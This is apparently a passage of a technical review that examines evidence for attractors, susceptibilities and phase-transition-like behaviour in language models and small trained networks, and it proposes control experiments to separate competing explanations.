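Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for signs of a chaotic attractor in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They added tiny random changes to the embedded prompt and used greedy decoding, so any difference between two outputs came from these changes.

In about 90% of pairs, the two runs produced identical tokens at first, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Then their tokens differed, and the distance jumped. Jaca and colleagues accept that these jumps prevent them from robustly estimating the Lyapunov exponent, the rate of exponential separation that normally defines chaos. They interpret the jumps as the way sensitivity appears in a system with discrete tokens.

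Near-ties between tokens could produce the same pattern without exponential growth. Suppose a change to the prompt shifts the gap between the two most probable tokens by about $\delta$ at every step. A different token wins only where the gap is smaller than $\delta$, so the average wait for the first difference is proportional to $1/\delta$. In a chaotic system, the wait instead grows as $\ln(1/\delta)$ divided by the Lyapunov exponent. If the wait is 200 tokens, halving $\delta$ should lengthen it to 400 if near-ties are the cause, but only to about 207 if the cause is chaos with an exponent of 0.1 per token. Jaca and colleagues already measure the time to the first different token, so repeating this for a wide range of $\delta$ would test the two explanations.

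An experiment with limited attention helps to identify why the runs differed. When each token could attend only to a moderate number of preceding tokens, the altered prompt left the attention window before it had changed any token, and the runs never separated. The runs did separate when the prompt stayed within the window, but there the disturbance never ends, because the model keeps attending to the altered prompt. The standard test for chaos instead shifts the initial state once and then lets the system run.

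Jaca and colleagues also report that the hidden states remain bounded, but normalization layers keep them bounded whether or not there is an attractor. They report that the hidden states in the last layer appear to lie on a fractal set of fairly low dimension. The estimated dimension depends on the distance measure, and they treat it as a sign of structure rather than an exact value. The study is good evidence that small changes can redirect a chain of thought, but it does not show that different prompts lead to a common set of states, as an attractor would require.

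### Feeding a model its own output

Some applications feed a model's output back to it many times. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, studied how easily inserted text diverts this process, mostly with gpt-4o-mini and runs of 30 steps. He compared three rules for updating the input: appending each output to the text so far, replacing the text with the latest output, and arranging the history as a dialogue. He converted the recent text at each step into a vector, grouped the vectors into clusters, and used the clusters as a proxy for basins of attraction.

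With the appending rule, about 40 inserted tokens were enough for half of the runs to end in a different cluster from an undisturbed run with the same prompt. The share levelled off near 67%. But pairs of undisturbed runs also ended in different clusters 35% of the time because of random sampling. The largest difference between disturbed and undisturbed pairs was about 32 percentage points, with 400 inserted tokens.

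The number of clusters limits these percentages. With three equally common clusters, for example, two unrelated runs would disagree 67% of the time, so a plateau at this level does not necessarily mean that a third of the runs resisted the disturbance.

Kaplanski also measured the share of runs that left their original cluster after the insertion and were outside it at the end. With only the last 12,000 characters in context, this share reached about 36% for insertions of 400 tokens. With the full history in context, it passed 50% at about 400 tokens and reached 75 to 80% at 1,500.

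These figures depend on what remains in the input, so they don't necessarily measure the height of a barrier between two basins. With the shorter history, the inserted text had usually dropped out of the input by the final step, so a run could recover because the text was gone. With the full history, the inserted text stayed in the input, so a run could remain diverted without having reached another attractor. One could separate these effects by inserting the text, letting the model write several outputs, deleting the insertion and then continuing the run. If the run still does not return to its original cluster, the outputs written since the insertion are enough to keep it in the new one.

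With the replacing rule, nearly every run switched clusters because the inserted text became the next state. When the model could read the insertion for one step but wrote the next state itself, switching fell to 12–32%. A high switching rate can therefore result from the update rule and be only weak evidence about the model.

The clusters are also not necessarily basins, because clustering methods such as the one Kaplanski used will divide even a uniform cloud of points into groups. He calls the patterns "attractor-like" and tests his own results thoroughly. For example, at high doses fewer runs stayed in the cluster they had entered after the insertion, which could have meant that some clusters were more stable than others. When he extended the runs by 50 steps, this drop shrank by 73%, so thirty steps were too few to treat the final clusters as settled.

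### Conversations between copies of a model

When two copies of a language model talk to each other without a task, they may drift toward the same themes in many conversations. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) that such conversations tended toward gratitude and spiritual themes, and called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. A simpler possible explanation is that both copies have the same prior, meaning a tendency from training to bring up certain themes when nothing else is required.

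How often a theme appears does not show whether it is an attractor. Suppose that at each turn, a conversation on another topic moves to the theme with probability $a$, and a conversation on the theme leaves it with probability $b$. In the long run, the theme takes up a share $a/(a+b)$ of the turns, which is 90% if $a=0.9$ and $b=0.1$, and also if $a=0.09$ and $b=0.01$. In the first case, the next turn has a 90% chance of being on the theme whatever the current topic is, so the model has a fixed tendency to produce the theme that the conversation does not affect. In the second, the conversation takes about 11 turns to reach the theme and then stays on it for about 100, so what the copies have already said affects whether the next turn is on the theme.

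Turn-by-turn records of many conversations would give both probabilities. Even a low chance of leaving has to be compared with the chance for other topics, because language models tend to stay on any topic that fills their recent input. One could start other conversations with an equal amount of text about another topic, such as bridge engineering. If these stay on bridges just as long, the persistence is not specific to the theme. If they drift to the theme, and conversations about the theme do not drift to bridges, there is a pull toward the theme.

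When every conversation ends up on the same theme, it is still hard to distinguish a pull toward that theme from a prior that takes several turns to appear. Evidence for separate basins would be stronger. To look for it, one could start half of the conversations on one theme and half on another, limit the models' context to the last few turns, and continue long after the opening turns have dropped out. A shared prior would eventually make the two groups alike. If they remained different for much longer than an ordinary topic persists, the themes would at least be metastable states of the exchange.

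## Intervening on a representation to see whether it governs the network

A variable can follow a change closely without influencing it. A compass needle next to a magnet turns one way or the other depending on the sign of the magnetization, so one could read the sign from the needle alone, but turning the needle by hand would hardly affect the magnet. Because the needle and the magnetization agree in every state one observes, one cannot tell by observation which of them the rest of the magnet follows. To find out, one has to change one of them and see what happens to the other.

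The same problem occurs in trained networks. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how Pythia-1B, a language model with saved checkpoints from throughout its training, completes nested brackets. A linear formula fitted to the hidden states in an early layer explained 86% of the variance in nesting depth before training began. Depth could therefore be estimated from the untrained network's hidden states, even though the network could not have been using it to complete brackets.

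Correlations over training can also mislead. For each of the model's 144 components (attention heads and MLP layers), Ji and colleagues measured how sensitive the predictions were to small changes in the component's weights, and how much removing its output changed the predictions. Changes in the two measures between neighbouring checkpoints had a median rank correlation of 0.51. When they replaced each component's removal effect with the median effect over all components, the correlation was still 0.50, so much of the agreement reflects a trend across the whole model.

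### Pushing the variable

One intervention is to apply a small push along the representation and measure the response per unit of push,

$$\chi_N(h) = \frac{\langle m\rangle_h - \langle m\rangle_0}{h},$$

where $h$ is the strength of the push and $N$ the size of the system. One halves the push until this ratio stops changing, which gives the susceptibility at that size, and then repeats the measurement on larger systems.

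In the Curie–Weiss magnet at $T=2$, the susceptibility is about 1 for both 100 and 10,000 spins. Between the same two sizes, it rises from about 12 to 117 at the critical temperature and from about 27 to 3,060 at $T=0.9$. The push used to measure it has to shrink as the system grows. At $T=0.9$, a push of 0.01 is already enough to put the larger magnet in the upward state, so the ratio of response to push would only roughly double between the two sizes.

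Adding a term to a neural network's loss and retraining it shows whether the variable affects the outcome of training, while adding a vector to a trained network's hidden state shows only whether the variable affects the computation. The strength of the intervention also has to be comparable across networks of different sizes. A magnetic field acts equally strongly on every spin, however many there are, but a vector of fixed length changes each unit less, on average, in a wider layer.

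A variable may matter even if intervening on it has no effect, because other parts of the network may compensate. Ji and colleagues found that removing all eight attention heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B had a much larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

### Holding the variable fixed

The other intervention is to keep the variable at its current value, replace everything else, and see whether the rest returns to the values predicted from the variable. In Haken's two equations with $\gamma=1$, the fast variable $s$ should settle at $u^2$. If we hold $u$ at 0.1 and set $s$ to 1, $s$ falls to 0.017 after 5 units of time and continues toward 0.01. If the value where $s$ settled depended on where it started, $u$ would not determine $s$.

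To try this on the hidden states of a trained network, we need two inputs for which the variable has nearly the same value. We keep the part of the first input's hidden state that lies along the representation and replace the rest with the second input's. The values need to be similar because arbitrary combinations may produce hidden states that the network never encounters. If the variable governs some behaviour, that behaviour should not change. We then replace only the part along the representation, using an input for which the variable has a different value, and the behaviour should change accordingly.

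A recurrent network can run for many steps after the replacement, so one can see whether the network settles. An ordinary transformer can run only its remaining layers. To test a variable of the training process, one would fix its value, scramble the other weights and continue training.

Ji and colleagues ran a similar test on bracket completion. They identified four sets of directions, 70 in total, that carry the current token, its position, the brackets still open and the answer. Keeping only these directions in the outputs of 24 components preserved 76% of the model's preference for the correct closing bracket over an incorrect one. Removing the 24 directions for open brackets from the components that write them lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random sets of 24 directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is good evidence that the model uses these directions. But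 about a quarter of the preference depends on something else, and the experiment does not test whether the discarded activity would return to values set by the 70 directions.

### When fluctuations predict the response

In equilibrium, one can calculate the response to a small push without applying it. Suppose that each state has a probability proportional to $e^{-E/T}$ and that the push adds $-hA$ to the energy, where $A$ is the quantity being pushed. States with above-average $A$ then become more probable, and the average of any other quantity $B$ changes at the rate

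$$\frac{d\langle B\rangle}{dh}\bigg|_{h=0} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{T}.$$

This is the static fluctuation–response relation. With $A=Nm$ and $B=m$, it gives the magnetic susceptibility, $N\,\mathrm{Var}(m)/T$.

The relation between variance and response need not hold for an ensemble of seeds. Consider a single weight $w$ with loss $w^2/2$, trained by gradient descent from random starting values with mean 0 and variance 1. After time $t$, the variance across seeds is $e^{-2t}$. Adding $-hw$ to the loss moves the average weight to $h(1-e^{-t})$. At $t=1$, the variance is 0.135 and the response per unit of $h$ is 0.63. At $t=3$, they are 0.0025 and 0.95. As training continues, the variance approaches 0 and the response approaches 1. If the original loss were flat, the variance would stay at 1 and the response would keep growing.

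Researchers who use seed variance as a susceptibility recognize this difficulty. Bi and colleagues say that their seed variance is not a literal thermodynamic response, and *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* distinguishes its seed ensemble from an equilibrium one. Measuring both the variance and the response of several variables would test whether a seed ensemble behaves like an equilibrium one. In equilibrium, the ratio of a variable's variance to its response is the temperature, so it must be the same for every variable. The networks in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* were trained at five values of weight decay, which acts approximately as a field on the sum of squared weights, so this comparison would require little new training.

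The relation should hold for the networks that Lavie and colleagues sampled with Langevin dynamics, if the sampling had converged. The spread of the copying coefficient across those networks would then predict the effect of a small push toward copying.

### Susceptibilities of language models

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, apply the relation to a language model by sampling weights around a single trained network instead of comparing seeds. They give each set of weights $w$ a probability proportional to

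$$\exp\left(-n\beta L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}|w-w^*|^2\right),$$

where $w^*$ are the trained weights and $L$ is the loss. The constant $n\beta$ sets how strongly a high loss counts against $w$, and $\gamma$ how strongly the samples are held near $w^*$. They draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.

Their field is a change in the data. They imagine mixing a small share $h$ of other text, such as computer code or legal opinions, into the training data, which changes the loss by $h\,\Delta L$. The quantity they observe, $\phi$, is the rise in loss when only one attention head's weights vary. Its susceptibility is

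$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\frac{d\langle\phi\rangle}{dh}\bigg|_{h=0} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\Delta L),$$

which they can estimate from samples on the original data.

Baker and colleagues calculated these susceptibilities for the 16 attention heads of a two-layer model with 3 million parameters, treating individual tokens in context as the added data. The largest principal component explained more than 95% of the variance in each layer and mainly reflected how tokens divide words. The second component explained only 1.8% of the variance in layer one and 0.4% in layer two, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit, which continues repeated text, from the other heads. This happened in all four models they trained from different seeds.

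These are susceptibilities, but not of an order parameter to its conjugate field. The change in data acts directly on $\Delta L$, while Baker and colleagues measure the response of $\phi$. In the magnet, the field acts on the magnetization itself, so the equilibrium susceptibility is proportional to a variance and cannot be negative. Because the covariance of $\phi$ and $\Delta L$ can have either sign, they can subtract a head's average and interpret a negative value as evidence that the head helps to predict a token, and a positive value as evidence that it suppresses the token.

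The experiment also does not compare networks of different sizes, which could show whether a susceptibility diverges. Such a comparison seems affordable, since Baker and colleagues report that measuring all the attention heads in one checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B cost about $5,000. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extends the method to 780,000 pairs of contexts and tokens from 13 kinds of text. This shows in more detail what each head responds to, but not whether a susceptibility diverges.

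A more basic concern is that the samples may not stay near the trained network. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that the standard sampling settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the weights were held closer to their trained values, the samples reflected little except that constraint. This doesn't show that the same happened in the 3-million-parameter model, but anyone who estimates susceptibilities this way should check that the sampled networks' predictions are still similar to the trained network's.

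### Testing the predicted response by retraining

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested the calculated effect by retraining the 3-million-parameter model with the loss on tokens associated with the induction circuit multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four seeds for each factor. With a factor of 0, the circuit almost never formed. With a factor of 4, it formed sooner, and the models often had three induction heads instead of one or two. The direction of the change agrees with the prediction, but this is a fairly easy test to pass, because with a factor of 0 there is little in the training loss that favors learning to continue repeated text.

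Their second experiment is harder to explain this way. Networks had to recognize correctly nested parentheses, but the training data also fit a simpler rule, which checks only that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find sequences that should favour one rule over the other, even though both rules classify them correctly. On test sequences that distinguish the rules, networks trained on the original data gave the answer required by nesting 31% of the time. Adding sequences chosen to favour the simpler rule lowered this to 0.4% over 100 networks, while adding sequences chosen to favour nesting raised it to 50%.

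One of Wang and Murfet's predictions failed. They expected the sequences that favour nesting to make the simpler rule a more complex solution, as measured by the shape of the loss around it, but both solutions became simpler, the nesting one more so. They suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a linear approximation. They also point out that the argument depends on the unproven hypothesis that ordinary training finds the solutions given the most weight by the sampled distribution.

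Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, used the method on a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers and had learned to favour long, heavily formatted ones. They reweighted 74,508 training comparisons and retrained. Accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6% on comparisons where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, and fell from 87.6 to 73.6% where the better answer had it. Both changes were in the intended direction. But Wang and colleagues chose the strength of the reweighting by trial, and they note that the response may not be linear at that strength. One could test this by repeating the experiment at a half and a quarter of the strength and checking whether the changes shrink in proportion.

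### Thresholds in steering curves

Activation steering adds a multiple $a$ of some direction to a hidden state while a trained model is running. Researchers then measure how often the model shows a certain behaviour. A common choice of direction is the average difference between the hidden states for two groups of prompts, such as those with honest and dishonest answers. A plot of the behaviour's frequency against $a$ often looks like it has a threshold, but this can come from the way the model turns hidden states into probabilities.

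Suppose that the push raises the log-odds of a token in direct proportion to $a$. The softmax function then gives

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+ca)}},$$

where $b$ is the log-odds without a push and $c$ the effect per unit of push. With $b=-5$ and $c=1$, the probability is 0.7% at $a=0$, 50% at $a=5$ and 99.3% at $a=10$. The hidden variable has no threshold, as one can see by plotting the log-odds, which form a straight line.

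Normalization adds another nonlinearity. Most transformers rescale each hidden state to a standard length before using it, so a strong push in one direction shrinks everything else. Suppose the original state has length 1 and supports one answer, while a perpendicular push of length $a$ supports another. If the scores are $g$ times the components after rescaling, the log-odds of the second answer are

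$$g\,\frac{a-1}{\sqrt{1+a^2}}.$$

With $g=20$, the second answer has a probability of 4% at $a=0.8$ and 93% at $a=1.2$. With $g=40$, these become 0.2% and 99.4%. If larger models are more confident and so have a larger $g$, their steering curves will get steeper with size and cross at $a=1$, much as expected at a phase transition, even though the units in this example do not interact. Dividing the log-odds by $g$, or measuring the hidden variable before the readout, would make the curves coincide.

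A steering experiment should report the hidden variable in later layers as well as the output, and include pushes of equal length in random directions. If $a$ is the strength of the push, the slope of the response curve near $a=0$ corresponds to a susceptibility. Claims of hysteresis need care because each pass through an ordinary transformer starts afresh from the text. If a behaviour continues after the push ends, the cause may simply be the words that the model wrote during the push.

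### Ignition in a global workspace

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues claimed that verbalizable representations, roughly those a language model can put into words, form a global workspace. The term comes from Bernard Baars's theory of consciousness, in which specialized processes in the brain exchange information through a shared workspace. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues added the idea of ignition, in which a stimulus above a certain strength triggers self-sustaining activity across many brain areas, while activity from a weaker stimulus dies away.

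Steering could test for ignition, which would be an all-or-none effect. The experiment would add a concept's direction to an early layer at increasing strengths and measure how strongly later layers represent the concept. If ignition occurs, the measurements near the threshold should fall into a low group and a high group, with few in between. Well above the threshold, steering harder should make little difference. If the response is graded, the later layers will instead pass through all the intermediate values.

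A transformer gives the same result each time it processes the same prompt with the same intervention, so an experimenter would need to add small random disturbances or vary the wording to get a distribution of results. The experimenter would also have to examine each prompt separately, because sharp thresholds at different intervention strengths average out to a gradual rise. The softmax alone could also make the output probabilities look all-or-none.

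A workspace does not require ignition. If many attention heads read the same direction, its content could be available throughout the model while its effect remained proportional to its strength. Evidence that verbalizable representations are widely available would therefore support the claim of a workspace, but not of a threshold. Even a threshold in each prompt would show only a bifurcation, not a phase transition, unless it sharpened with network size in a way that normalization and softmax could not explain.

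### A proposed test with the frequencies of modular addition

The following proposed experiment would test whether networks trained on modular addition break a symmetry of their task, as a magnet does when it settles into a mostly upward or mostly downward state. The numbers given for it are calculations, not experimental results.

Relabelling the numbers by multiplying each one by the same nonzero constant leaves the task unchanged. When the task is addition modulo 97, multiplying by 5 turns a wave of frequency 5 into one of frequency 1. A suitable multiplier can turn any of the 48 frequencies into any other, so the task favours none of them. Bi and colleagues avoided Fourier strengths because these presuppose a basis specific to the task. They are necessary here because relabelling doesn't change the spectral contrast, so the contrast cannot show which frequency a network favours.

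The two-layer network in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* is suitable for the test because it has a separate input for each number, and its random initial weights, weight decay and optimizer treat all numbers alike. One could confirm this by relabelling the initial weights together with the data and training again, which should produce the same network with its frequencies permuted, apart from rounding errors. If it doesn't, the set-up favours some frequencies and the test cannot proceed.

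**Variable.** Let $P_k$ be the squared strength of frequency $k$ in the incoming weights, averaged over the hidden neurons, and let $x_k$ be its share of the total over all 48 frequencies. The proposed order parameter is

$$m = \frac{48\sum_k x_k^2-1}{47},$$

which is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and 1 if the network uses only one. It distinguishes between neurons that choose frequencies independently and neurons that agree:

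| State of the network | $m$ with 500 neurons | Trend with $N$ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.00002 | Falls as $1/N$ |
| Each neuron picks one frequency at random | 0.002 | Falls as $1/N$ |
| All neurons use the same five frequencies | 0.18 | Stays near 0.18 |

If both the seed and the random data split vary, the average of each $x_k$ has to be 1/48 whatever the networks do, just as the average magnetization of a finite magnet without a field is zero. Equal averages would therefore only confirm that the code is correct, so the evidence has to come from $m$ in individual networks.

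One would train networks with 125, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 hidden neurons at seven training fractions from 0.2 to 0.8, with ten splits at each fraction and ten seeds per split, for a total of 3,500 networks. The output should be an average over the neurons, and the learning rates should let the hidden features change by similar amounts at every width. Some runs should last twice as long, to check that $m$ has stopped changing.

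If $m$ falls as $1/N$ at every training fraction, the neurons' frequencies are independent of one another and there is no collective order. Nanda and colleagues' network relied on about five frequencies, but it was a transformer whose neurons all received the same embeddings, so the two-layer network may behave differently. If $m$ stays positive at every fraction, it does not separate two phases. If it rises from zero over a range of fractions that does not narrow with width, the change is a crossover. The Binder cumulant and the other size tests would also apply here.

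A random split of the data can favour some frequencies by chance and so act as a weak field. To detect this, one would compute the overlap $\sum_k x_k y_k$ between pairs of networks, where $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the shares of frequency $k$ in the first and second network. If each network uses five equally strong frequencies, the overlap is 0.2 when they use the same five and averages 0.021 when their choices are unrelated. An overlap near 0.2 between networks trained from different seeds on the same split would mean that the data determine the choice.

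One can also remove this field completely. Multiplying both numbers in a pair by the same nonzero number preserves their ratio, so the 9,408 pairs other than (0, 0) form 98 groups of 96, one for each ratio. Training on 49 complete groups uses half the table and favours no frequency. If networks generalize from such a split but $m$ falls as $1/N$, the order seen with random splits came from the data and was not spontaneous.

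One can apply a field favouring a single frequency $k$ by adding $-hP_k$ to the loss from the start of training, and reduce $h$ in steps at each network width. If the symmetry breaks spontaneously, the field needed to make a network choose frequency $k$ should shrink as the width grows. This prediction fails if the response per unit of field levels off with increasing width. The control applies a field of the same size to a random mixture of all 48 frequencies, which should favour none of them on average.

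If $m$ stays positive but weak pushes do not become more effective, small imbalances in each run's initial weights might determine its frequencies. Repeating the experiment with initial weights rescaled so that all 48 strengths are equal would test this explanation.

**Replacement.** The last test starts with trained networks and randomizes the phases of the waves, the assignment of frequencies to neurons and the outgoing weights. Training then continues, with each frequency's part of the incoming weights rescaled after every update to hold the network's 48 shares fixed. Networks with the same shares, trained on the same fraction of the table, should return to the same test error and the same sum of squared weights. If they settle at different values, the shares leave out something that matters, and $m$, which contains even less information, cannot be the order parameter on its own.
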